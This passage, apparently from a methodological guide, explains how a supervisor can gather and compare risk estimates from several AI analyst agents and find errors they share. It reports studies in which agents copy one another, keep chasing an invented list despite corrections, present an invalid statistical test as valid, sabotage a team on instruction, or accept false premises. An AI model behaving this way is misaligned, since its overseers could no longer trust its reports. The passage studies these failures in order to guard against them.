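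In the earlier example, five independent analysts are each right 80% of the time, and their majority is right 94.2% of the time. As a simple case, suppose that instead of voting they keep copying randomly chosen colleagues until all five agree. If three start with the right answer, the group ends with it only 60% of the time, although a majority vote would always have chosen it. Over many questions, the group is right 80% of the time, no better than one analyst.

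Shaikh's council lost about 4% of its correct majorities, whereas pure copying would have lost between 20% and 40%, depending on the size of the majority. Its members were apparently responding to the quality of the arguments, or returning to an answer that GPT-4 usually gives when asked twice. Either would help on questions the model mostly gets right, but not on a trap question of the kind described earlier, where most of the analysts start out wrong.

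Other research gives more reason for caution. Reid and colleagues cite two studies of conformity. Weng and colleagues found a substantial tendency to conform in a range of leading models, and Zhu and colleagues found that this tendency is closely related to how confident an agent was in its first answer. Developers train models to be agreeable to users, which may also make the models agreeable to one another. Reid and colleagues note that current tests measure how easily an agent adopts a wrong answer but not how firmly it then holds it. Such persistence may be a serious problem, since the agents in the AI Village kept searching for the invented list despite repeated corrections.

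### Teams and their best members

Discussion could still be worthwhile if the best-informed analyst persuaded the rest. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford, Emory and Apple, tested this with teams of four agents that discussed each task for four rounds. In one task, the teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a fire on a yacht, and only one agent in each team had the coast guard's expert reasoning. The teams' rankings had 56% more error than the expert agent's own. Telling the teams which agent was the expert did not help, and their rankings then had 59% more error than the expert's.

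Transcripts from another survival task and a mock student election suggest why teams fall behind their experts. The non-experts tended to propose compromises between the expert's position and their own, and the more often they did so, the further behind the team fell. Larger teams also did worse. The same habit limited the damage done by an agent instructed to sabotage the team. These tasks used small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may defer to experts more readily.

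Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger models on 100 questions from each of five public benchmarks. Their main finding is that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, where "best member" means whichever agent did best on each question. Nobody can identify that agent without the answers, so a comparison with the single model that was best overall is more useful to a supervisor.

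| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team discussion | Best single model | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 79% |

The teams came within two points of the best single model on four benchmarks and fell well behind on MATH-500. They also did better than a vote without discussion on all five, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that most of the benefit comes from voting. Differences of two or three points mean little with only 100 questions, but the 14-point lead over voting on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to dismiss. Pappu and colleagues deliberately chose models of unequal ability, so weaker models could outvote a strong one, and discussion probably gave the strong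 one a chance to persuade them. But if a supervisor had already known which model was best, asking it alone would have been as accurate as a team discussion and taken much less computation.

Discussion has a clearer benefit when analysts hold different facts. In the student election task, each agent had information about one candidate that the others lacked, and only the combined information revealed the best candidate. Teams that did not know who held what had 66% more error than an agent with all the facts. Telling teams which agent knew about which candidate reduced the excess to 17%, although both figures are uncertain by about 17 points either way. These results are relevant when a supervisor has divided the evidence among the analysts.

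Agents can also read one another's work to check it without changing their own estimates. In Gao and Xiao's later system, a reviewing agent compared another agent's code with the data and the agreed methods. Across ten assessments, reviewers found five errors serious enough to stop the process and about 40 other major ones. One agent had presented an invalid procedure as a randomisation test. Conformity was less of a danger in these reviews because the reviewer had no estimate of its own to adjust towards the one it was checking.

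*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the evidence on teams as mixed and dependent on the task. In risk assessment, analysts probably help each other most by sharing facts that others missed. Sharing an estimate without supporting reasons is the most harmful exchange, because the other analysts can copy the estimate but have no reason to believe it.

### Private estimates first, then one exchange

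A reasonable compromise is to collect sealed estimates first, then allow one anonymous exchange. Like Delphi and IDEA, this procedure lets analysts learn from one another without losing their first judgments. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding other agents' answers during the first response and keeping later interaction short, because false agreement tends to grow over several rounds. None of the studies above tested this exact sequence, so the supervisor should try it on reference questions before relying on it.

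Removing the names is not enough to prevent copying, since the top reports in Gao and Xiao's experiment were also anonymous. The supervisor can instead circulate a list of the facts and arguments from all the reports, each with its source. The list omits the estimates and the number of analysts who made each point, and its order varies between analysts. Each analyst then revises its estimate alone and names any item that changed it.

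The supervisor keeps both sets of estimates. In the invented hospital case, the six original estimates range from 4% to 20%, and their average in log-odds corresponds to 8.3%. If each run simply moves three quarters of the way towards that average in an open discussion, the estimates then range from 6.9% to 10.4%, but their average is still 8.3%. The discussion has hidden most of the disagreement without making the combined estimate more accurate, so a supervisor with only the second set would think the question far more settled than it is.

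Estimates can also change because one run found something the others missed. Suppose the run that gave the 20% estimate noticed that the hospitals' backups use the same administrator password as the main network. The other runs may raise their estimates after reading this, which would raise the average. The supervisor can ask the hospital group whether the claim about the password is true. If it is false, the second set of estimates is worthless, but the supervisor still has the first.

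In Shaikh's data, the first answers helped indicate how reliable the final consensus was. The council continued on every question until it was unanimous. Its consensus was wrong on 7 of the 261 questions (2.7%) where all five instances had agreed from the start, and on about 17% of those that had needed discussion. Anyone who saw only the final answers could not have told the two groups apart.

Each model in the hospital ensemble runs twice, so the supervisor can also test whether the exchange has any effect. One run of each model receives the list of facts and arguments, and the other reconsiders its report without it. If both runs change by about the same amount, the change comes from reconsidering rather than from the exchange. Three pairs are too few for a firm conclusion on one question, but the pattern should become clear over a few dozen questions.

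## Measuring disagreement between reports

When the supervisor opens the sealed reports, it has to determine how much they disagree and about what. A single number can't show both, because a scenario analysis contains probabilities, severity ratings, a list of scenarios and the reasoning behind them. For example, two reports can give the same probability but share almost no scenarios.

| Part of the report | Measure | Low value | High value |
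|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Standard deviation of the log-odds | Estimates lie close together | Estimates differ by a large factor |
| Severity ratings | Krippendorff's alpha | Near 0, ratings match no better than chance | Near 1, analysts rate each scenario alike |
| Scenario lists | Jaccard overlap | The lists have little in common | The lists are nearly the same |
| Causal steps | Size of the log ratio of two reports' probabilities for each step | The reports agree on that step | The dispute lies at that step |
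| Cited evidence | Jaccard overlap of the original sources | The reports rest on different evidence | The reports rest on the same evidence |

The standard deviation and the log ratios rise with disagreement, while alpha and the Jaccard overlap rise with agreement.

### Probabilities

If n reports give the log-odds x₁ to xₙ, with mean x̄, their standard deviation is

s = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)].

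The six estimates in the invented hospital case are −3.18, −2.94, −2.75, −2.44, −1.73 and −1.39 in log-odds. Their mean is −2.41, which corresponds to 8.3%, and their standard deviation is 0.71. The range within one standard deviation of the mean runs from 4.3% to 15.5%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would run from 7.5% to 9.1%, a range too narrow to affect most decisions.

Gaps in percentage points are misleading when the event is rare. Model A's two runs are 1 point apart and Model C's are 5 points apart, which makes Model C look five times as erratic. But A's second estimate is a quarter higher than its first and C's is a third higher, so the gaps in log-odds are much closer, at 0.23 and 0.35.

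Log-odds can also exaggerate disagreement. Estimates of 0.001% and 0.01% are as far apart on this scale as 10% and 53%, although a hospital group might reasonably ignore both. An estimate of zero has no finite log-odds, so if an analyst reports 0%, the supervisor should ask it for the smallest probability it would defend. It therefore helps to give the range in percentages beside the standard deviation.

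### Spread within and between models

Because each model in the hospital ensemble ran twice, the supervisor can estimate how much of the spread comes from chance differences between runs and how much from differences between models. The variance within a model is half the squared difference between its two results. This is 0.027 for Model A, 0.048 for Model B and 0.061 for Model C, and the average is 0.045.

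The models' own averages are −3.06, −2.60 and −1.56, and the variance of these three numbers is 0.590. Some of that is still luck, since an average of two runs keeps half of the variance within a model. Subtracting half of 0.045 leaves 0.568 as the variance between models. The two parts add up to 0.613, of which about 93% lies between models. (The total is larger than the square of 0.71 because the plain standard deviation treats the six runs as six separate analysts, when they come from only three models.)

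More runs of the same models would therefore hardly narrow the uncertainty. If the three models are typical of those the supervisor might have chosen, the variance of the ensemble's average with r runs per model is

(0.568 + 0.045/r) / 3.

Two runs per model give 0.197, and a hundred runs give 0.189. Six different models run once each would give 0.102, with the same total number of runs as in the two-run case. None of these figures includes errors that all the models share.

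Three models are too few to estimate precisely how much of the variance lies between models. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 24% to nearly 100%. The result also depends heavily on Model C. Without it, the variance between models falls from 0.568 to 0.089 and the share from 93% to 70%. The models in this example disagree mostly because Model C's estimates are higher than those of the other two, so the supervisor should read Model C's reports before paying for more runs. Repeating the calculation on other questions would show whether Model C usually gives high estimates or has found something about this hospital group.

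### Severity ratings

Analysts often rate severity in grades, for example from 1 (minor delays) to 5 (deaths likely). Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from research on how consistently people classify texts, compares the disagreement in such ratings with what chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

If the grades are evenly spaced, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two analysts' ratings of the same scenario. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings, regardless of scenario. Alpha is 1 when the analysts agree perfectly, about 0 when their ratings are unrelated to the scenarios, and negative when they disagree more than chance would predict.

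| Invented example: severity from 1 to 5 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers destroy the backups | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Backups survive but take days to restore | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Staff shut systems down as a precaution | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Attackers disable a laboratory supplier | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Here Dₒ is 0.5 and Dₑ is 3.45, so alpha is 0.86. By convention, social scientists rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

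Alpha can be low even when the analysts nearly agree. Suppose all four scenarios were severe, and on each one two analysts gave a 4 and the third gave a 5. Alpha would be −0.375, because ratings of such similar scenarios would often agree by chance. So the supervisor should also look at the ratings themselves.

Four scenarios are also too few for a reliable value. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) describes software that estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data. The software accepts missing ratings, which matters because few scenarios will appear in every report, and it can treat grades as ranks if the steps between them are uneven.

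The usual thresholds for alpha need careful interpretation in an ensemble. Researchers who classify texts want interchangeable coders, so a high alpha is a good result for them. Analyst agents may score just as high because they have the same habits.

### Scenario lists

The Jaccard overlap of two lists is the number of scenarios on both, divided by the number on at least one. Suppose Model A lists eight scenarios, Model C lists six, and four scenarios are on both lists. Together the lists contain ten distinct scenarios, so the overlap is 0.4.

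A low overlap does not always mean that the analysts see the danger differently. If all four scenarios on one list also appear on a list of twelve, the overlap is only 0.33. Incomplete lists can produce the same value. Suppose a model can produce 20 scenarios and includes each one in a given run with a probability of one half. Two runs will share about five scenarios out of the fifteen that appear in either, so their overlap will be about 0.33 even though both draw on the same 20.

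The natural baseline for the overlap between different models' reports is the overlap between two runs of one model. If both overlaps are 0.33, the supervisor has no sign that the models consider different routes, and further runs would lengthen each model's list. If runs of the same model overlap by 0.7 and runs of different models by 0.3, the models probably do consider different routes.

Someone must first decide which descriptions refer to the same scenario. "A stolen password" and "a phishing email" may be one scenario or two, and a loose matching rule will raise every measured overlap. The supervisor can set the rule in advance, for example that two scenarios match if they have the same entry point, failed system and consequence. Whoever applies the rule should not know which model wrote which description.

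### The same number for incompatible reasons

Suppose Model B's first run reaches its 6% in three steps. Attackers have a 20% chance of entering the network, a 60% chance of encrypting the critical systems once inside, and a 50% chance of then keeping the emergency departments closed for 48 hours. Another report also gives 6%, but its steps are 60%, 20% and 50%. The standard deviation of the two totals is zero, even though the reports disagree about the first two steps.

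The reports nevertheless describe the hospital differently. In one, it has strong outer defences and a network that is easy to move through, and in the other it has the reverse, so a hospital following one report would spend its security budget in a different place than if it followed the other. The reports also cannot both be right about the steps. The probability of a closure is 2% if the lower figure is right for both disputed steps, and 18% if the higher figure is right for both.

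Comparing the steps exposes this. When two reports break the same route into the same three steps, with probabilities s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₁′, s₂′, s₃′, the log ratio of their totals p and p′ is the sum of the log ratios of the steps:

ln(p/p′) = ln(s₁/s₁′) + ln(s₂/s₂′) + ln(s₃/s₃′).

For the two reports at 6%, the terms are −1.10, +1.10 and 0, so the large disagreements cancel. The supervisor should look at the size of each term as well as the total.

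The same calculation shows where a visible gap comes from. Suppose Model A's 4% is the product of 50%, 40% and 20%, while Model C's 20% is the product of 50%, 50% and 80%. Of the total log ratio of 1.61, the encryption step contributes 0.22 and the closure step 1.39, or 86%. Using Model C's figure for encryption in Model A's report would raise the estimate from 4% to only 5%, while using its figure for closure would raise it to 16%. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about whether the hospitals could reopen within 48 hours. If the reports used different steps, the supervisor would have to match them first and count any step that appears in only one report as a disagreement.

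The Jaccard overlap of cited evidence should count original sources. Five news articles that repeat one insurer's survey count as one source. Two reports that use the same evidence and reach different estimates must differ in how they interpret it. If they use different evidence, either analyst might change its estimate after reading the other's sources.

Software can make a first comparison of long texts by turning each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The cosine is close to 1 when the texts are similar. In *Disagreement as Data* (2026), AI agents sorted educational data into categories, and Tajik, Borchers and colleagues used this measure to find the passages that most needed a person's attention. The agents' disagreements also revealed categories with vague or overlapping definitions.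 But two texts can make opposite claims in similar wording. "The backups would survive because they are offline" and "the backups would not survive because they are not offline" use almost the same words, so someone still has to read the disputed step even when the cosine is high.

### What the structure of a disagreement predicts

In March 2026, *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether these comparisons, which take effort, give the supervisor more information than counting votes does. It used five agents running on one model, Qwen3.5-27B, each instructed to reason in a different style, such as devil's advocate or systematic verifier. The agents answered 2,750 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from four public benchmarks.

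Whenever the agents disagreed, the same model read their explanations and scored how much the two sides relied on the same evidence, whether the minority added new information, how strong the minority's argument was, how confident the majority sounded and how complex the reasoning was. It also recorded whether the two sides' reasoning diverged early, midway or only at the conclusion. A simple statistical model, trained on questions with known answers, then combined these scores with the vote to estimate the probability that the majority was right.

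Jiang measured each method by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen question with a right majority a higher confidence score than one with a wrong majority. Guessing would give 0.5. On average, vote counting reached 0.770 and the DiscoUQ method 0.802. A single call to the model, which read all five answers and gave its own answer with a confidence, reached 0.791. DiscoUQ's gain over vote counting was largest on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (0.867 against 0.798), but it did worse than vote counting on the science questions of ARC-Challenge (0.766 against 0.796). When the vote was 3 to 2 or closer, the single call did better on average than DiscoUQ (0.736 against 0.711).

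The method improved the probabilities more clearly than the ranking. Its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.4 for vote counting. This is useful to a supervisor who must say how far to trust a majority, but the method requires a set of questions with known answers. Training on three of the benchmarks and testing on the fourth worked about as well as training and testing on the same one. All four contain exam-style questions, so this result does not show that the method would transfer to estimating the probability of a hospital closure.

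The method was of little use on unanimous questions, where there is no disagreement to analyse. Jiang reports a score of 0.59 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, only slightly better than guessing. Even this small advantage is hard to explain, since the method gives unanimous answers default scores without analysing them. A supervisor cannot expect this approach to find errors that all the analysts share.

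When Jiang replaced two of the five agents with agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, the group disagreed less often, but vote counting better predicted whether the majority was right. Its score on TruthfulQA rose from 0.798 to 0.881. How often the analysts disagree is therefore a poor measure of a panel's quality.

### Comparing agents' disagreement with people's

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, June 2026) compared the disagreements of AI agents with those of people. Five agents running on the same model judged whether to keep or remove 600 online comments from a collection in which several people had rated each comment for hate speech. The agents' instructions emphasised different concerns, including harm, free expression and the law. Wawer and Chudziak sorted the comments by whether the agents' explanations were similar and whether their verdicts agreed. Their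 follow-up, *Knowing When to Escalate*, repeated this with 1,000 comments from the same collection.

| Agents' explanations | Agents' verdicts | Human disagreement (0 to 1), June study | Human disagreement, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Agree | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak propose a default response to each pattern. When the agents agree on a verdict, the system accepts it, and keeps their explanations if those differ. When both verdicts and explanations differ, it looks for more context. When the verdicts differ but the explanations are similar, it sends the case to a person. Wawer and Chudziak consider this last pattern the most likely sign of a conflict of values, because the agents seem to understand the comment similarly but weigh it differently.

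The data support only part of this scheme. People clearly disagreed more about comments that split the agents. But human disagreement differed between the two kinds of split by only 0.03 in the June study and 0.08 in the follow-up, which is weak support for treating them so differently. The rule for accepting verdicts that rest on similar explanations also looks doubtful, because people disagreed about those comments almost as much as about the ones that split the agents. This result is uncertain because it rests on only 24 comments in the June study and 41 in the follow-up, but it fits the idea that agreement means more when analysts reach it through different reasoning.

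The follow-up also compared the scheme with simpler signals. On the scale Jiang used, the scheme scored 0.72 at identifying the comments that most divided people, compared with 0.66 for the split in the agents' votes and 0.68 for the difference between their explanations. The scheme had a similar advantage over comparing explanations alone when tested with two other models. The advantage disappeared when all five agents had identical instructions and differed only in the randomness of their output. The useful disagreement came from the perspectives the researchers wrote into the prompts, so it does not reveal the agents' own values.

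Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that the method cannot show why people disagree. People may disagree about a comment because they have different values, because its context is missing, or because some of them were careless. To distinguish these causes, the supervisor has to look at the individual claims.

### Tracing a dispute to its premises

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, developed a method for this, which they first posted in December 2025. It breaks an argument into premises of five types:

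- facts about the present or past
- forecasts
- causal claims
- definitions
- evaluations of what is good or bad

Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, do each task separately, and GPT-4.1 compares their work and makes the final decision.

The method then compares arguments in pairs. It first checks whether one person could hold both conclusions. If so, the two arguments do not really conflict. If not, it looks for premises that contradict each other and checks whether each contradiction would disappear if the two sides settled another one. Any contradiction that would remain is a root of the dispute.

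Koçak and colleagues applied this method to what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. One comparison was between Yann LeCun, who considers catastrophic risks from AI manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who considers controlling superintelligent AI impossible. They found seven contradictions but only three roots. Four of the seven depended on whether AI will become superintelligent gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, so they do not differ in values on this point. Counting all seven separately would have made the dispute look much broader than it is.

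Across whole debates, many arguments that appeared to conflict did not. Optimistic and pessimistic arguments actually conflicted in 82% of pairs about extinction, compared with 37% about jobs and 26% about human relationships. The causes of the conflicts also differed.

| Share of root disagreements | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
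| Facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Evaluations | 11% | 7% | 33% |

The arguments often relied on facts, but the disagreements rarely stemmed from them. In the debate about extinction, facts made up 39% of the premises and 19% of the roots of the disagreements. Evaluations mattered most in the debate about relationships, where speakers disagreed about whether a bond with a machine can be as good as one with a person. Evaluative disputes were more common in that debate than the mix of premises would predict, but it included few arguments and the difference was not statistically significant.

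Unstated premises are the main difficulty in using such a method. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, which the models had to infer. Speakers left 43% of evaluations and 40% of definitions unstated, compared with 9% of facts. A supervisor is better placed than a podcast listener because it can require each analyst to list its assumptions and definitions in its report.

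The evidence for the method's accuracy is incomplete. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they had checked an earlier version on the same 30 summaries, so the revised method may do less well on new material. They also did not check how it classified the disagreements. In the debate about extinction, the two models found the same conflict 74% of the time and placed it at exactly the same premises 60% of the time. When they found the same conflict, they agreed on its type in about 85% of cases. This is good enough to produce a list of likely disputes, but a person should check the classification before acting on it.

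### Responding to each kind of dispute

Koçak and colleagues argue that different kinds of disagreement need different remedies. Evidence can settle disagreements about facts and, eventually, forecasts, and research can narrow disagreements about causes. Disagreements about definitions need translation, and those about values need negotiation. In a supervised ensemble, this suggests the following responses.

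| Dispute over | Invented hospital example | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | One report counts diverted ambulances as a closure, another does not | Fix the wording and have every analyst answer again |
| Facts | One report describes the backups as offline, another as connected to the network | Ask the hospital group, then send all the analysts the same answer |
| Causal steps | One report expects restoration within a day, another within a week | Arrange a test, or calculate the result under each assumption |
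| Values | One report treats cancelled operations as worse than a leak of patient records, another the reverse | Put the choice to the people responsible for the hospitals |

Before measuring disagreement, the supervisor should check that the reports use the same definitions. If Model C had counted diverted ambulances as closures, its 15% and 20% could be compatible with Model A's 4% and 5%, and the supervisor should not treat the difference as uncertainty about the hospitals.

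A factual dispute is often the easiest kind to settle, provided that somebody checks the fact. If the analysts disagree about whether the backups are offline, a technician can look, so a vote would be pointless. If nobody can find the answer in time, the supervisor can record the dispute and show what the estimate would be under each possible answer.

Causal disputes can take longer, so the supervisor should begin with the step that moves the estimate most. In the comparison of Models A and C, that is the closure step, which a trial restoration of the backups would help to estimate. A better estimate of the encryption step would barely change the result. It also helps to check whether several disagreements have the same cause. The two models may differ on how long restoration takes, how many patients would have to go elsewhere and how much the attack would cost, all because one assumes that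 attackers can reach the backups. One question to the technicians could then resolve all three disagreements. Disagreements about forecasts, such as whether criminals will attack more hospitals next year, usually have to remain open, and the spread between the estimates is then part of the answer.

Someone with the authority to settle a dispute over values should decide it. Averaging severity ratings of 2 and 5 gives 3.5, which neither analyst's reasoning supports, and hides the choice from the people who will live with the consequences. The agents' positions also don't show how many people hold each view, since those positions may come from the instructions or from the models' training. The supervisor can state the competing priorities, show how each would change the ranking of the risks, and leave the choice to the hospital group's board.

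## Finding errors that all the analysts share

Measures of disagreement compare the analysts' reports with one another, so they miss any error that all the reports contain. Suppose again that run i gives the estimate t + b + eᵢ, where t is the right answer, b the shared error and eᵢ the random error. The difference between runs i and j is eᵢ − eⱼ, which contains neither t nor b. No calculation using only the estimates can separate t from b, because if the right answer were higher by 1 and the shared error lower by 1, every estimate would be unchanged.

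### What the spread leaves out

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out how spread and error are related. They were writing about groups of neural networks, but the algebra holds for any set of numerical estimates. Each estimate's error, xᵢ − t, is the sum of its distance from the group's average, xᵢ − x̄, and the average's own error, x̄ − t. Squaring this sum and averaging over the n estimates leaves only two terms, because the distances from the average add up to zero. Rearranging them gives

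(x̄ − t)² = Σ(xᵢ − t)²/n − Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/n.

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the estimates minus their spread.

In the invented hospital case, suppose that engineers test the hospital group's own systems and correctly put the probability of a closure at 30%. In log-odds, the six estimates then have an average squared error of 2.85 and a spread of 0.42, so the squared error of their average is 2.43. (The spread is slightly less than 0.71², the square of the standard deviation, because this formula divides by n rather than n − 1.) The table shows what would change if every analyst's figure had been higher or lower by the same amount.

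| Invented example, right answer 30% | Ensemble's average | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every estimate 0.5 higher | 12.9% | 1.54 | 0.42 | 1.12 |
| As reported | 8.3% | 2.85 | 0.42 | 2.43 |
| Every estimate 0.5 lower | 5.2% | 4.66 | 0.42 | 4.24 |

The ensemble's error nearly quadruples from the top row to the bottom, and the spread does not move.

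Large disagreement among the analysts shows that their estimates have large errors. A squared error cannot be negative, so the analysts' average squared error is always at least as large as their spread. Whatever the true probability of a closure, the six estimates are typically off by at least 0.65 in log-odds. But a small spread does not imply a small error, as Krogh and Vedelsby note.

They also proposed using disagreement to decide which answers to look up next. In their experiment, five networks learned a simple function better from the points on which they disagreed most than from random points. For a supervisor, this policy has a serious gap because it never selects questions on which all the analysts give the same wrong answer. The supervisor should therefore also check a random sample of the questions on which the analysts agree. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer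 on groups of similar AI systems, suggests treating unanimity on ambiguous or novel questions as a possible warning sign.

Testing for errors that all the analysts share requires something from outside their reports. Reference questions and planted mistakes should come before the real assessment. Coherence checks and changes of wording can accompany it, and comparisons with outside estimates usually come last because they require the most resources.

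### Reference questions

The supervisor gives each analyst the same questions with known answers. The analysts use the same tools and report format as in the real assessment, and are isolated in the same way. The supervisor then averages the errors across all the analysts to detect a shared bias, and correlates each pair's errors to see whether they go wrong on the same questions.

Questions with numerical answers work best, because yes-or-no outcomes inflate the correlation between errors, as they did for the three forecasting models. For example, it is better to ask what share of the hospitals hit by ransomware that year diverted ambulances than to ask whether one particular hospital did.

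For multiple-choice questions, the supervisor can use the chance-adjusted agreement that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define as

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two analysts give the same answer, and c_exp is the share expected if they were independent. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and each question has k options,

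c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

The first term is the chance that both analysts are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same option. A κ of 0 means the analysts agree as often as independent analysts of the same accuracy would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

Suppose two analysts answer 100 questions with four options each, and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 74, and they give the same wrong answer on another 12, so c_obs is 0.86. Independent analysts with the same accuracy would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%, so κ is 0.60. If each analyst had been right 92.5% of the time, the same c_obs would give a κ of only 0.02.

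The measure has a weakness that matters for risk questions. Goel and colleagues' full version uses the probabilities each analyst gives to the options, and c_obs is the chance that an answer drawn from one analyst's probabilities matches an answer drawn from the other's. If both analysts give a disaster a probability of 1%, that chance is 98.0%. If one gives 1% and the other 0.1%, it is 98.9%, so the pair that differs by a factor of ten appears to agree more. Correlating errors in log-odds is safer for small probabilities.

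When equally accurate analysts answer yes-or-no questions, κ equals the ordinary correlation between their errors, so it too can hide the trap questions described earlier. The supervisor should also list the questions that every analyst got wrong and read the reports on them, since a common cause may be obvious once the answer is known.

### How much the reference questions can show

A correlation measured on a few dozen questions is imprecise. The usual way to calculate its confidence interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts a measured correlation r into ½ ln((1+r)/(1−r)), a quantity with a standard error of about 1/√(N−3) for N questions. The table gives the resulting 95% intervals and the effective number of analysts they imply for an ensemble of three.

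| Measured correlation | Questions | 95% interval | Three analysts count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 50 | 0.63 to 0.86 | 1.10 to 1.33 |
| 0.77 | 568 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 1.15 to 1.22 |
| 0.30 | 50 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 1.45 to 2.86 |
| 0.30 | 568 | 0.22 to 0.37 | 1.72 to 2.07 |

Fifty questions are enough to show that analysts are very similar, because every correlation between 0.63 and 0.86 leads to the same conclusion. But fifty are too few to show that analysts are different, because a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible both with three nearly independent analysts and with three that are equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent ones. These intervals assume roughly normal errors, so they are probably too narrow when a few large misses dominate.

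Rare shared errors are even harder to find. If all the analysts have a blind spot that affects 1% of questions, a random set of 50 questions has a 61% chance of including none of the affected ones.

Reference questions also tend to be about ordinary events, because those have known answers. The 568 questions in Spiro's study each had at least 20 human forecasters, so they concerned matters people were following. Analysts who do well on such questions may rely on news coverage and past frequencies that do not exist for an unprecedented disaster. Without that evidence, they might all fall back on the same few well-known documents, which would raise the correlation, or guess in different ways, which would lower it, and a test on everyday questions cannot show which will happen.

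Small probabilities are also difficult to score. If an analyst gives each of 50 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and none occurs, the result hardly counts against the analyst, because this would happen 61% of the time if the forecasts were right and 95% of the time if the true probability were 0.1%. The supervisor can instead ask about events that are rare for any one organisation but well recorded across thousands, such as fires that close a hospital. The supervisor can also test the steps of a scenario. Complete closures may be too rare to study, but there may be many records of how long hospitals took to restore their backups.

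An analyst may also know the answers already. Spiro set aside the 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right, but this filter could catch a leaked answer only if it had reached all three. It probably also removed questions that were merely easy. Without those 154 questions, the human forecasters' Brier score worsened from 0.084 to 0.100, so they had scored about 0.04 on the ones removed. Removing only correct answers also made the models look worse, and two of them scored barely better on the remaining questions than if they had always forecast 50%.

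A cleaner solution is to use events that happened after the models' training, provided the agents' search tools cannot reach later pages. Another is to use private records. In the invented hospital case, the group could ask the analysts to predict the results of its past backup tests, which it has never published.

### Planted mistakes and missing facts

The supervisor can test whether analysts question what they are told by inserting one false statement into a copy of a brief and seeing which of them notice. In the invented hospital case, the altered brief might state that all the backups are offline, although the network diagram in the evidence file shows them connected.

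Language models often let such statements pass. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into queries with five strengths of wording, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims on average, and between 37% and 70% under the strongest wording. The lower figures are more relevant here because a well-written risk brief does not demand support for a conclusion. The researchers also read 240 answers, from two of the models, that supported a false claim, and found that the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning in 57% of them.

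*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages by including a false statement in requests for study materials or academic papers. The models objected in 65.3% of their replies, and less often when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. Analysts may treat the supervisor's brief as a similar authority and object less often to false statements in it. In 29.4% of replies, the models mixed objections with praise or confirmation. A report can likewise object to a false statement and still rely on it, so the supervisor should check whether the statement influenced the estimate.

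An analyst's confidence gives almost no warning that a question contains a false assumption. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which contained a false assumption. Signals of confidence in the models' answers distinguished the two halves with scores of only 0.50 to 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking directly whether a question was sound did not solve the problem either. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and the faulty ones 0.84.

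Made-up details can mislead models as easily as false claims can. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* reports a study in which researchers put one made-up detail, such as a nonexistent blood test, into each of 300 medical queries. Six chatbots elaborated on the detail in 50% to 82% of cases.

The supervisor can also remove a fact that the estimate depends on. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked essential information. After extra training, one model identified the missing information in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%. When a model identifies the gap but answers anyway, the failure is hard to see in the final answer. More reasoning does not reliably fix this. *AbstentionBench*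 (2025) found that training models to reason made them worse at declining unanswerable questions, even as their other answers improved.

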